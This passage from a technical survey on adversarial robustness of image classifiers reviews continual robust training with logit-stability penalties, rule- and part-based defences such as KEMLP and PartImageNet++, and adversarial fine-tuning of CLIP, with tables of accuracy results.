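where h gives the network's logits and C is the set of changes allowed in training. Suppose an attack can move an image's logits from (2, 0) to either (1.5, 0.5) or (2.5, −0.5). These two points are 1.41 apart, so the penalty before scaling is 1.41. The hope is that logits which vary little within C will also vary little just outside it. The 2022 theory assumes that the new attack can make every change in C and more, which isn't true of a defender who trains on ℓ2 noise and then meets a warping attack.

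In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 against twelve attacks: ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv and the eight from ImageNet-UA. They also tried a version that takes less compute because it needs no search. It penalises the distance between the logits of the clean image and those of a copy with random noise.

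| Training attack | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on training attack | StAdv accuracy | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.1% | 70.0% | 0.8% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
| ℓ2 | Variation | 90.0% | 70.4% | 13.4% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| ℓ2 | Uniform noise | 88.3% | 66.7% | 26.2% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| ℓ∞ | Variation | 82.6% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
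| ℓ∞ | Uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

Both penalties helped, mostly against StAdv and ReColorAdv. The noise penalty gave the highest union accuracy, but at 8.4% this is still very little protection. With ℓ∞ training, the noise penalty also lowered accuracy on the attack used in training by ten points.

The choice of training attack mattered more than the penalty. Dai and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the twelve attack types without the penalty. The ℓ∞ network had the highest average accuracy, at 48.7%, followed by ℓ2 at 44.3% and JPEG at 42.3%. Training on snow gave 20.8% and on Gabor noise 16.6%. A defender who can train on only one attack should therefore choose an ℓp attack, although the evidence on which one is mixed, since ℓ2 did better on ImageNet-UA and ℓ∞ did better in this comparison.

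### Eight unseen attacks on CIFAR-10

In 2022, Croce and Hein compared perceptual training with training on several norms, using eight attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Three are sparse attacks that change a few pixels (ℓ0), a patch, or the frame around the image. The other five are fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warping and JPEG changes. The table includes E-AT, which runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch.

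| Training | Clean | ℓ0 | Fog | JPEG | Average of eight | Union of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.9% | 7.3% | 36.0% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| ℓ1 | 83.5% | 40.9% | 35.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual | 82.6% | 23.3% | 53.5% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| MAX, three norms | 80.1% | 35.1% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
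| E-AT | 79.1% | 39.5% | 34.8% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

E-AT had about twice the union accuracy of perceptual training, and it takes no more compute than ordinary adversarial training. The perceptual network was a ResNet-50 and the others were WideResNets, so part of the difference may come from the architecture.

E-AT's advantage over ℓ∞ training comes entirely from the sparse attacks and JPEG. On fog, snow, Gabor noise and elastic warping, E-AT was one to three points worse. Sparse attacks resemble the ℓ1 attacks that E-AT trains on, so they were only partly unforeseen. Fog was unusual because the ordinary network resisted it better than every adversarially trained network except the perceptual one. Training on several norms seems to protect against attacks related to those norms, but these results show little sign that it helps with weather or warping.

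### Updating the network when an attack appears

If broad training can't stop every new attack, the defender can at least shorten the time for which each one works. Dai, Xiang and colleagues defined this goal, continual adaptive robustness, in *Position* (2024). At any time t the defender knows a set of attacks K(t), which grows as researchers or a security team discover more. The measure of success is the union loss, the average over images of the highest loss that any known attack can cause. The definition sets two limits on it, and a grace period Δt:

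- While any known attack is newer than Δt, the union loss must be at most δ_unknown.
- At all other times it must be at most δ_known, which is lower.

A company might, for instance, accept a union error of 70% on the day someone publishes an attack but require 50% from the next day. Retraining from scratch with MAX after each new attack allows a low δ_known but requires a long Δt. Training once for broad robustness and never updating requires no Δt, but δ_known has to be high.

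This goal simplifies what *Position* calls adversarial resilience, which also involves the complications of adapting on test examples. Continual adaptive robustness assumes that the defender finds out about each attack and can reproduce it. That is realistic when a research group publishes the attack. If someone uses it in secret, the defender first needs a monitoring system that can detect and reconstruct it, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

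### Why steady logits should help

The obvious way to update a network is to fine-tune it on the new attack, but this can destroy robustness to the old ones. Dai and colleagues proved a bound on how different a network's losses under two attacks can be. If L₁ and L₂ are the average losses and L₁ is the larger, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · average over n images of (d₁ + d₂) + D

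Here d₁ and d₂ are the maximum Euclidean distances that the two attacks can move an image's logits from their clean values. M₁ is the most the loss can change per unit of that distance, which is √2 for cross-entropy. The last term, D = M₂√(ln(2/ρ) / 2n), accounts for sampling error, where M₂ is the largest possible loss. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, D is only 0.6% of M₂.

The proof starts from the fact that the difference between the losses on two attacked versions of an image is at most M₁ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the sum of the distances from each version's logits to those of the clean image. Hoeffding's inequality then extends the result from the sample to the average over all images.

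For example, suppose an image has clean logits (2, 0) and the first class is correct. An ℓ2 attack moves the logits to (1.5, 0.5), and a StAdv attack moves them to (0, 2). The losses are 0.31 and 2.13, a gap of 1.81. The logits move by distances of 0.71 and 2.83, which sum to 3.54, so the bound without D is √2 × 3.54 = 5.0, nearly three times the true gap.

This result led them to adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), which adds to the training loss

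λ · average over images of max over x′ ∈ C of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

The ℓ2 in its name refers to the distance between logits, so the penalty works with any attack. In the earlier example, where the attack can reach (1.5, 0.5) or (2.5, −0.5), ALR is 0.71 and the variation penalty is 1.41. In general, the variation penalty is between one and two times ALR, which explains why the two perform similarly. ALR searches for one perturbation instead of two, and using a single-step search keeps computation low. ALR resembles TRADES, except that it compares logits instead of using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare probabilities.

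The theorem is weaker support for ALR than it may seem, so the case for ALR rests on experiments. The bound contains d₁ and d₂, but the defender can only reduce the term for the attack in use. Nothing guarantees that the logits will also move less under an unknown attack. The theorem also limits the gap and not the loss itself, so even a useless network that gives every image the same logits satisfies it. Finally, the theorem compares two attacks on one network, while forgetting is a change in the network between before and after fine-tuning.

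### Four attacks in sequence

The main experiment trained a CIFAR-10 WideResNet for 100 epochs on ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each on StAdv, ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 and ReColorAdv, in that order. The table shows how much the network forgot when each update used only the newest attack.

| Update on | Accuracy under | Without ALR | With ALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | ℓ2 | 69.7% → 45.5% | 69.8% → 62.2% |
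| ℓ∞ | StAdv | 54.5% → 11.2% | 61.5% → 47.3% |
| ReColorAdv | StAdv | 11.2% → 3.9% | 47.3% → 25.8% |

ALR slowed the forgetting but didn't stop it. Final union accuracy was 19.2% with ALR and 2.5% without it. The remedy is to keep training on the old attacks too, which is always possible because the defender still has the code for them. Dai and colleagues extended E-AT's sampling rule, which favours attacks with a higher recent error, to any list of attacks. With this rule and ALR, union accuracy after all three updates was 34.9%. Each update took 2.9 to 3.5 hours.

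Much of this robustness was present before any update. After training on ℓ2 attacks with ALR, the network had 48.2% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 2.1% without ALR. Its union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.3%. The first update halved union accuracy to 15.3%, because fine-tuning on ℓ2 and StAdv cut ℓ∞ accuracy from 34.0% to 15.4%. Accuracy recovered once fine-tuning included ℓ∞ attacks. An update can therefore make a network more vulnerable to undiscovered attacks, and a test on known attacks wouldn't reveal this.

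The StAdv result depends heavily on the penalty strength, λ. In separate runs, accuracy against StAdv was 4.3% at λ = 0.2 and 17.4% at λ = 0.5, while the main experiment used λ = 1 for initial training. Dai and colleagues tested StAdv and ReColorAdv with 20-step attacks because AutoAttack covers only ℓp norms. Stronger attacks might lower these scores.

### Is the penalty worth its cost?

The next table compares total training times on CIFAR-10, including the initial training and all three updates. The networks initially trained against ℓ∞ attacks were then updated against StAdv, ReColorAdv and ℓ2, in that order.

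| Method | Hours | Union accuracy, four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, MAX | 61.1 | 37.4% |
| From scratch, AVG | 51.6 | 30.4% |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 13.2 | 30.8% |
| ℓ2 first, sampled updates | 15.7 | 29.4% |
| ℓ2 first, sampled updates with ALR | 26.9 | 34.9% |
| ℓ2 first, MAX updates | 26.8 | 36.0% |
| ℓ∞ first, sampled updates | 14.7 | 37.2% |
| ℓ∞ first, sampled updates with ALR | 21.0 | 38.2% |
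| ℓ∞ first, MAX updates | 26.1 | 41.5% |

With ALR, sampled updates came within 2.5 points of MAX training from scratch in less than half the time. They also gave higher average accuracy over the four attacks, 58.9% compared with 54.2%. But MAX updates without a penalty did slightly better in the same total time. Starting with ℓ∞ attacks helped more than the penalty did. With that start, plain sampled updates reached 37.2% in 14.7 hours, so they took less time and were more robust than the ALR run that started with ℓ2.

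Most of ALR's computing time goes to the initial training, which took 17.2 hours with the penalty and 8.7 without it. The appendix of the same paper gives 11.2 and 8.4 hours for what appear to be the same runs, so the penalty could increase training time by as little as a third or nearly double it. The times for training from scratch also count only the epochs up to the best one, so they somewhat understate how long that approach would take in practice.

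Training from scratch with random sampling takes only 13.2 hours, but the defender must know all four attacks at the start. Dai and colleagues estimate that retraining from scratch after every discovery would take 44 hours in total. Each new attack would also work for 11 to 13 hours before the new network was ready, compared with about three hours for an update.

The results on the other two datasets are less favourable to ALR. The table shows final union accuracy over the same four attack types.

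| Dataset and first attack | Sampled updates | Sampled updates with ALR | MAX updates | MAX from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.3% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 55.3% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.6% | 52.0% | 54.2% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.6% | 8.1% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.8% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 19.2% |

MAX training from scratch performed best on both datasets, although MAX updates came within about a point of it when the network started with ℓ∞. ALR added 6.3 points on ImageNette when the network started with ℓ2, but it added little or nothing elsewhere and lowered union accuracy in one case. Dai and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 is too hard, since even its clean accuracy was only 60% to 70%.

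On ImageNette, the updates improved robustness surprisingly little when the network was first trained against the ℓ∞ attack. Its union accuracy over all four attacks was 50.3% before training on the other three and 50.6% after three sampled updates.

These comparisons suggest starting from an ℓ∞-trained network, keeping the old attacks in every update, and using MAX for the updates if there is time, in that order of priority. ALR is worth trying when the network was first trained on ℓ2 attacks. The paper doesn't report repeated runs for these comparisons, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

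### Where in training the penalty helps

Dai and colleagues also tested the two stages separately on ImageNette, using all 144 pairings of a first attack and a new one from the twelve types. When they used ALR only in fine-tuning, union accuracy over the two attacks rose for most pairs, but clean accuracy tended to fall. Union accuracy rose by 7.9 points when the first attack was ℓ2 and the new one was snow, and by 8.7 points when the first was StAdv and the new one was Kaleidoscope.

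The random-noise penalties improved robustness to unseen attacks when used in initial training, but in fine-tuning they lowered union accuracy for many pairs. One likely reason is that they tend to reduce accuracy on the attacks used in training. In initial training, this loss comes with broader protection, but during an update, the attacks used in training are the ones the defender needs to stop. A defender could therefore use noise to save compute in the long initial run, then use ALR or no penalty in the updates.

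### Updates on full ImageNet

Dai and colleagues' experiments stop at ImageNette's ten classes. Croce and Hein's work on the full ImageNet dataset gives some idea of what to expect at larger scale, although it covers only ℓp norms. They took an XCiT-S transformer trained on ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for one epoch on ℓ1 attacks alone. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose to 33.9%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 25.2%. Fine-tuning for one epoch with E-AT instead, which also trains on ℓ∞ attacks, lowered ℓ∞ accuracy only to 36.4%. A model at this scale can therefore gain robustness to a new attack quickly but lose robustness to the old one, and continuing to train on the old attack limits that loss.

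Updating a network to resist warping or recolouring attacks may take more than one epoch, because these attacks are less similar to the norm-bounded attacks that published networks were trained on. If ten epochs were enough, as they were on CIFAR-10, the update with a three-step attack would take about 17 hours on the eight V100s in the earlier Swin-B example, compared with a week for the original training.

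## Does domain knowledge make image classifiers more robust?

Domain knowledge can make a classifier much more robust when the task is to recognise a few distinctive objects, but on ImageNet the gain has been only about one percentage point. The idea is that facts about objects hold under every type of attack. A stop sign is octagonal and carries the word STOP, whether an attacker adds noise, stickers or fog. A system that checks these facts might therefore resist many attacks without training on any of them. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) argues that conventional defences lack the reasoning ability to detect illogical predictions, such as a stop sign with the wrong shape.

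### Combining a classifier with rules

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combined an ordinary classifier with detectors for simpler features. Their system, KEMLP, uses two kinds of rule to connect a feature B with a class A:

- A permissive rule has the form "B implies A". If the sign carries the word STOP, it is a stop sign.
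- A preventative rule has the form "A implies B". If the sign is a stop sign, it is an octagon.

A factor graph combines the evidence. Each rule adds its weight to the score of every answer that is consistent with it, and the main classifier adds its own weight to the answer it predicted. If S₁ is the total score for "stop sign" and S₀ is the total for "not a stop sign", then

P(stop sign) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₀))

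The full formula also has a bias term, which we can set to zero here. Suppose the weights are 1 for the main classifier, 1.5 for the STOP rule and 1 for the octagon rule. An attack makes the main classifier miss a real stop sign, but both detectors still work. The label "stop sign" is consistent with both rules, so it scores 2.5. "Not a stop sign" scores 2, with 1 from the main classifier and 1 from the octagon rule, which allows other signs to be octagons. The probability of a stop sign is therefore 0.62.

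| Situation | Main classifier | STOP found? | Octagon found? | S₁ | S₀ | P(stop sign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, no attack | stop sign | yes | yes | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Stop sign, main classifier fooled | other | yes | yes | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Stop sign, word detector fooled too | other | no | yes | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.27 |
| Speed-limit sign, main classifier fooled | stop sign | no | no | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |

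In the third row, the detector doesn't find the word "STOP", so the STOP rule doesn't apply and both answers satisfy it. The octagon rule can't make up for this because it can only count against a stop sign. In the last row, the octagon rule exactly cancels the main classifier's mistake.

KEMLP learns the weights from labelled examples. The main classifier is almost perfect on clean images, so training on those alone would give it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore randomly flip its output on some examples to simulate an attack without running one.

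### Do the models fail independently?

The theory behind KEMLP assumes that the models make independent errors, once we know the correct label and whether someone has attacked the image. In its simplest case, there are n detectors of each kind, and they work equally well on clean and attacked images. The main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. The system's accuracy is then at least

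1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is the probability that a detector gives evidence for the correct answer and ε is the probability that it gives evidence for the wrong one. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the guarantee is 97% for five detectors of each kind but only 51% for one. In the road-sign experiments, each sign had one rule of each kind, so the theory promises little there even if the errors are independent.

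The stop-sign example shows why independence matters. Suppose an attack fools the main classifier on 50% of stop signs and the word detector on 20%, while the octagon detector always works. With the weights above, the system is wrong only when the main classifier and the word detector both fail. This happens on 10% of the signs if the failures are independent, but on 20% if the word detector fails only where the main classifier does. An attacker who knows about both models would look for changes that fool both at once.

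Classifiers can also fail together without the attacker intending it. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) points out that noise aimed at one classifier may affect others, even when they recognise unrelated concepts. It also studies attacks that fool chosen classifiers while leaving the rest accurate, which would let an attacker target the ones that matter most.

KEMLP gives its models different inputs to reduce shared failures. GrabCut, a conventional segmentation program, separates the sign from the background. Some detectors then receive only the pixels of the sign's border, while others receive an outline of its contents.

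### Results on road signs

Gürel and colleagues tested KEMLP on 32×32 images of 12 types of German road sign, chosen partly for their diverse appearance. The table compares an ordinary network with one trained on 40-step PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The attacks had full access to the main classifier but did not target the detectors. For fog, snow, JPEG changes, Gabor noise and warping, the table shows results for the stronger of two settings.

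| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary with rules | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| ℓ∞ noise, 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Fog | 34.2% | 62.8% | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Snow | 24.5% | 53.2% | 34.9% | 57.1% |
| JPEG changes | 27.0% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 68.7% |
| Gabor noise | 32.4% | 65.2% | 53.8% | 68.9% |
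| Elastic warping | 24.3% | 52.4% | 24.5% | 49.3% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 90.0% |

Rules helped the ordinary network against ℓ∞ noise as much as adversarial training did. Under the next five attacks, which neither network had trained on, the ordinary network with rules was 11 to 39 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network without rules. The sticker result is less certain because Gürel and colleagues tested only 40 images, to which they added the stickers digitally.

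Training a network on the right attack can protect it as well as rules do, but the protection transfers poorly to other attacks. A network trained on small rectangular patches had 90% accuracy under the sticker attack without rules. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ noise was 28.8%, and adding rules raised this to 68.0%.

The results in the table are somewhat optimistic because Gürel and colleagues chose the share of flipped training outputs separately for different groups of attacks, which a defender facing an unknown attack couldn't do. However, they also report that a fixed share of 50% consistently beat the baselines over 46 attacks and random corruptions.

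### Could an attacker target every detector?

Fooling the main classifier gives the attacker no direct way to fool the detectors. Ordinary PGD can't attack the whole system at once because GrabCut and some other steps have no usable gradient. So Gürel and colleagues trained a substitute network to imitate the system's answers, attacked the substitute, and tested the resulting images on the real system.

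In this test, adversarial training did better than rules under ℓ∞ noise of 8/255. The ordinary network with rules kept 76.2% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the adversarially trained network alone and 89.4% for the two defences together. Among the other attacks, rules on the ordinary network did better than adversarial training under fog (60.7% against 45.1%) and snow, worse under JPEG changes and Gabor noise, and equally well under elastic warping.

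A substitute gives the attacker much less information than full access to all the models. A stronger test would replace the steps that block gradients with smooth approximations, or use an attack that needs no gradients. Gürel and colleagues didn't run such an attack tailored to their defence, so the accuracies they report are upper limits on the system's robustness.

### Rules about inputs and rules about predictions

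Domain rules are harder to evade when they apply directly to the input. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studied records of network traffic and features of phishing websites. For example, a network connection that uses UDP can't have flags that belong to TCP, a different protocol. A security system can discard any record that breaks this rule without relying on a neural network to detect the violation.

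They learned the rules from data by listing every possible rule of a certain form, then deleting each one that a real record violated. For example, if the data have two yes/no features and the real records are (no, no) and (yes, yes), the remaining rules require the two features to be equal. This produced 5,330 rules for the traffic data and 1,995 for the phishing data.

Up to 82% of PGD's adversarial examples broke the rules, compared with less than 2% of genuine test records. Changing these examples to obey the rules made many of them harmless and restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy. But Sheatsley and colleagues designed an attack that changes the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The rules therefore make an attack harder but don't prevent it.

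Almost no such rules apply to pixels, since any combination of values from 0 to 255 is a valid image. Rules about octagons and words apply to a model's predictions, which an attacker can change. Learning rules for pixels would also be impractical because the learning time grows exponentially with the number of features. These datasets had only 10 and 11 features, while even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

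### Penalising contradictory predictions

Instead of training separate detectors, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, trained one network to give each image several labels that should agree. They turn each rule into a penalty. For "every cat is an animal", it is

p(cat) × (1 − p(animal))

where p is the network's score for a label, between 0 and 1. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the weighted sum of the penalties. The penalties need no correct labels, so they also work on unlabelled images. If the training set already has every label, the rules add no new information during training.

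The penalties can also help detect attacks at prediction time. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a motorbike produces scores of 0.9 for cat, 0.2 for animal and 0.8 for vehicle. The cat rule gives a penalty of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A second rule, "no vehicle is an animal", adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total of 0.88 is far above the value for a consistent prediction, so the system refuses to classify the image.

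Setting every score to zero would satisfy both rules, so Melacci and colleagues add a rule that each image must belong to at least one class. They set the rejection threshold to reject about 10% of ordinary validation images, a substantial loss for a classifier that must label every image.

This method takes far less computation than KEMLP. Checking the rules requires no extra run through the network, and training doesn't involve running an attack. On CIFAR-100, adding rules that connected the 100 classes with 20 broader categories raised the better network's clean accuracy on the 100 classes from 60.5% to 61.6%.

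The main weakness is that an attacker can include the same penalties in the attack. To turn the motorbike into a cat, the attack would also raise the animal score and lower the vehicle score. Melacci and colleagues found that such an attack can bypass the defence but needs a larger change to the image. They leave open how easily an attacker could work out the rules. For CIFAR-100 this would be easy, since the broader categories are part of the public dataset. Also, an attack that turns a cat into a dog breaks none of the rules about animals and vehicles.

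KEMLP can sometimes correct a mistake because its detectors provide separate evidence for the right answer. Melacci and colleagues' check can only reject the image. Rejection is useful if a person can take over, but a self-driving car still has to decide whether to stop.

### Checking the rest of the scene

Rules can also describe which objects belong together. A monitor on a desk next to a keyboard is plausible, but a traffic light there is suspicious. Melacci and colleagues used similar rules for objects and their parts, such as "a handlebar belongs to a bicycle or a motorbike".

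These checks work best on scenes with several recognisable objects, because a close-up of one object gives little context. They can also reject genuine photographs of unusual scenes. An attacker can evade them by choosing a wrong label that fits the scene. For example, the toaster sticker from the first section could pass, since a toaster beside a banana is normal in a kitchen. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) designs attacks that exploit this weakness, using a knowledge graph, which records how labels relate.

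### Proving that the rules hold under attack

Certified reasoning doesn't need to assume that the models' errors are independent, because its proofs cover every change within some radius, including changes designed to fool all the models together. Suppose we can prove that no such change affects the word detector or the octagon detector on a particular stop sign. In the earlier example, the probability of a stop sign then can't fall below 0.62 within that radius, even if the attacker fully controls the main classifier.

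*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) develops this idea for a pipeline of sensing models followed by a reasoning component. It proves that certifying the reasoning step is computationally hard in general, then gives certification algorithms for Markov logic networks and one family of Bayesian networks. Markov logic networks attach weights to logical rules, much as KEMLP does. The pipeline had significantly higher certified robustness than a single neural network.

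*CARE* (2022) also combines learning with a Markov logic network. It obtains its certificates from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Prediction takes a lot of computation because many copies must run through several models. The certificates cover only changes within a radius, so they provide no guarantee against a large sticker or a warped image.

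### Recognising objects by their parts

Part-based classifiers learn which parts make up an object, so researchers don't have to write a separate logical rule for each class. Sitawarin and colleagues developed one in 2022 that outlines an object's parts and passes the result to a very small classifier. Another, called ROCK, predicts the parts and scores each class with a separate judgement step. Both used small datasets because few images had part labels. ROCK's judgement step has no gradient, which may have made ROCK look more robust than it is.

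*Feature Averaging* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect part labels to help. In the setting it studies, gradient descent produces neurons that each respond to several features, and an attacker can exploit this by combining features in one perturbation. More detailed labels improved robustness in both the paper's theory and its experiments. Training a network's gradients to follow edges, as described earlier, also uses general knowledge about objects.

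In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended part labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They labeled 100 images per class and trained a segmentation network to label the remaining 1.2 million or so. A simple rule removes impossible labels, such as a radio's button in an image of a cat.

They then trained a ResNet-50 with smooth activations on two-step ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255. During training, small extra layers predict the parts at three levels of detail, and the error in these predictions is added to the classification loss. The extra layers aren't needed after training, so the final network takes no more computation than an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 test images.

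| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, radius 2 | ℓ1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training with part labels | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% | 24.3% | 6.2% |

Part labels improved every score, including accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks that the network hadn't trained on, but the gains were small. Li and colleagues' improved training recipe had already raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.5 points over the best earlier ResNet-50 in their comparison, more than the part labels added. Overlapping convolutions, covered in an earlier section, raised another network's ℓ2 accuracy by 11 points without any new labels.

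The method is also sensitive to its design. Supervising only the last of the three levels gave 36.9% ℓ∞ accuracy, lower than with no part labels. Using only the human labels, without those from the segmentation network, gave 33.0%, perhaps because the network overfitted to the labelled images. A two-stage design like the earlier part-based classifiers reached 38.7%, but needed more than twice as many parameters at prediction time.

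### Can this approach reach a thousand classes?

These methods shift much of the work from generating attacks to describing objects. The work of describing objects doesn't grow with the number of attack types, but it can grow quickly with the number of classes.

| Method | Classes in the largest test | Human work | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEMLP | 12 | 24 rules and labels for each feature | 19 |
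| Melacci and colleagues' penalties | 100, plus 20 broader categories | rules linking the classes | 1 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | about 8,000 hours of labelling | 1 |

KEMLP took a lot of computation even with 12 classes. Training its 18 detectors for 50,000 batches each took about 1.8 million passes. The 40-step adversarial training it was compared with ran for 3,000 batches of the same size, or about 246,000 passes. The detectors might have needed fewer batches, but training without attacks doesn't guarantee less computation.

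Gürel and colleagues left out the other 31 sign types in their dataset because writing the rules and building the detectors would have taken too much engineering work. At the same ratio of detectors to classes, ImageNet would need about 1,500 detectors. A single network could predict all the features at once, but its predictions would depend on mostly the same layers, so they would probably be wrong at the same time more often.

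Many ImageNet classes also can't be told apart by a simple rule. Dog breeds, for instance, have the same parts and belong to the same broader category. A language model could quickly suggest finer differences, such as the shape of the ears, but someone would still have to train detectors that recognise them under attack.

For PartImageNet++, fifty annotators labelled 91,000 images, spending about five minutes on each, and the team reused existing labels for another 90 classes. They took most part names from the public database Wikidata and asked volunteers about objects it didn't cover. Some objects, such as flatworms, have no obvious parts, so the annotators outlined these whole. Existing segmentation models couldn't do this labelling, because VLPart failed to identify the parts of unfamiliar objects and SAM outlined regions without naming them.

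The dataset is now public, so other ImageNet projects can reuse its part labels. The extra layers add about 4.5 million parameters during training and none afterwards, so using part labels adds fairly little overhead to a planned adversarial training run, even relative to a gain of one point.

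## Can pretrained models or extra computation at prediction time carry the cost?

Starting from a pretrained model can save much of the training computation, but the model still needs some adversarial training. CLIP, a widely used pretrained image model, had 0% accuracy on attacked ImageNet images, and two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 44% at a radius of 4/255. Extra computation at prediction time can protect a classifier without any adversarial training, but it must be repeated for every image. For a mid-sized ImageNet network, the total can exceed the computation used in a week-long training run after about ten million predictions.

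### Does pretraining on more images give robustness free?

Large-scale pretraining gives some protection against attackers who alter images without studying the model. Zimmerli compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included random colour shifts, overlaid semi-transparent geometric patterns, ordinary corruptions and artistic renditions. The attack success rate is the share of a model's correct classifications that become wrong after the image is changed.

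The drop of 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in data, mentioned earlier, adds up to 13.5 points between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. But networks trained on more data also tend to be larger. In a formula that included both data and network size, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a network ten times as large lowered it by 12.5. By that estimate, the increase to 22 billion images lowers the rate by only 2 points. The networks also differ in many other ways, so the split between data and size is uncertain.

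The choice of training images seemed to matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. The best SigLIP networks came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as much data. Most of the CLIP networks did worse than the size of their web-collected datasets would predict.

None of these tests uses gradients, and attacks that do can eliminate the benefit. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, but *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2/255 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 0.0%.

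### Two epochs of fine-tuning

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity. This method, called zero-shot classification, works for any list of classes, including ones CLIP wasn't trained on. Some chatbots that accept images, such as LLaVA, also use CLIP's image encoder.

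An earlier method, TeCoA, applies ordinary adversarial training to this encoder, using the sentences for ImageNet's classes. That can distort the embeddings of everything else. The method of Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE, uses no labels or text. For each image x, it minimises

max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², where ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder. PGD searches for the attacked image z whose embedding under φ is farthest from φ₀'s embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance.

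Suppose the original embedding is (3, 4) and the attack moves it to (4, 3). The loss is the squared distance between them, 1² + 1² = 2. If the text embedding for the correct class points along (3, 4), the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.96. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding moves by a distance d, its similarity to any sentence changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the original embedding. That limit is 0.57 here, much larger than the actual change of 0.04. But it holds for any sentence, which is why FARE can protect classes it has never seen.

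Each method ran for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps. FARE used about 46 passes per training image, compared with 800 for the week-long Swin-B run described earlier, although CLIP's encoder is a larger network. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. They tested the encoders with two Auto-PGD attacks. The last three columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

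| Encoder and training radius | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
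| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

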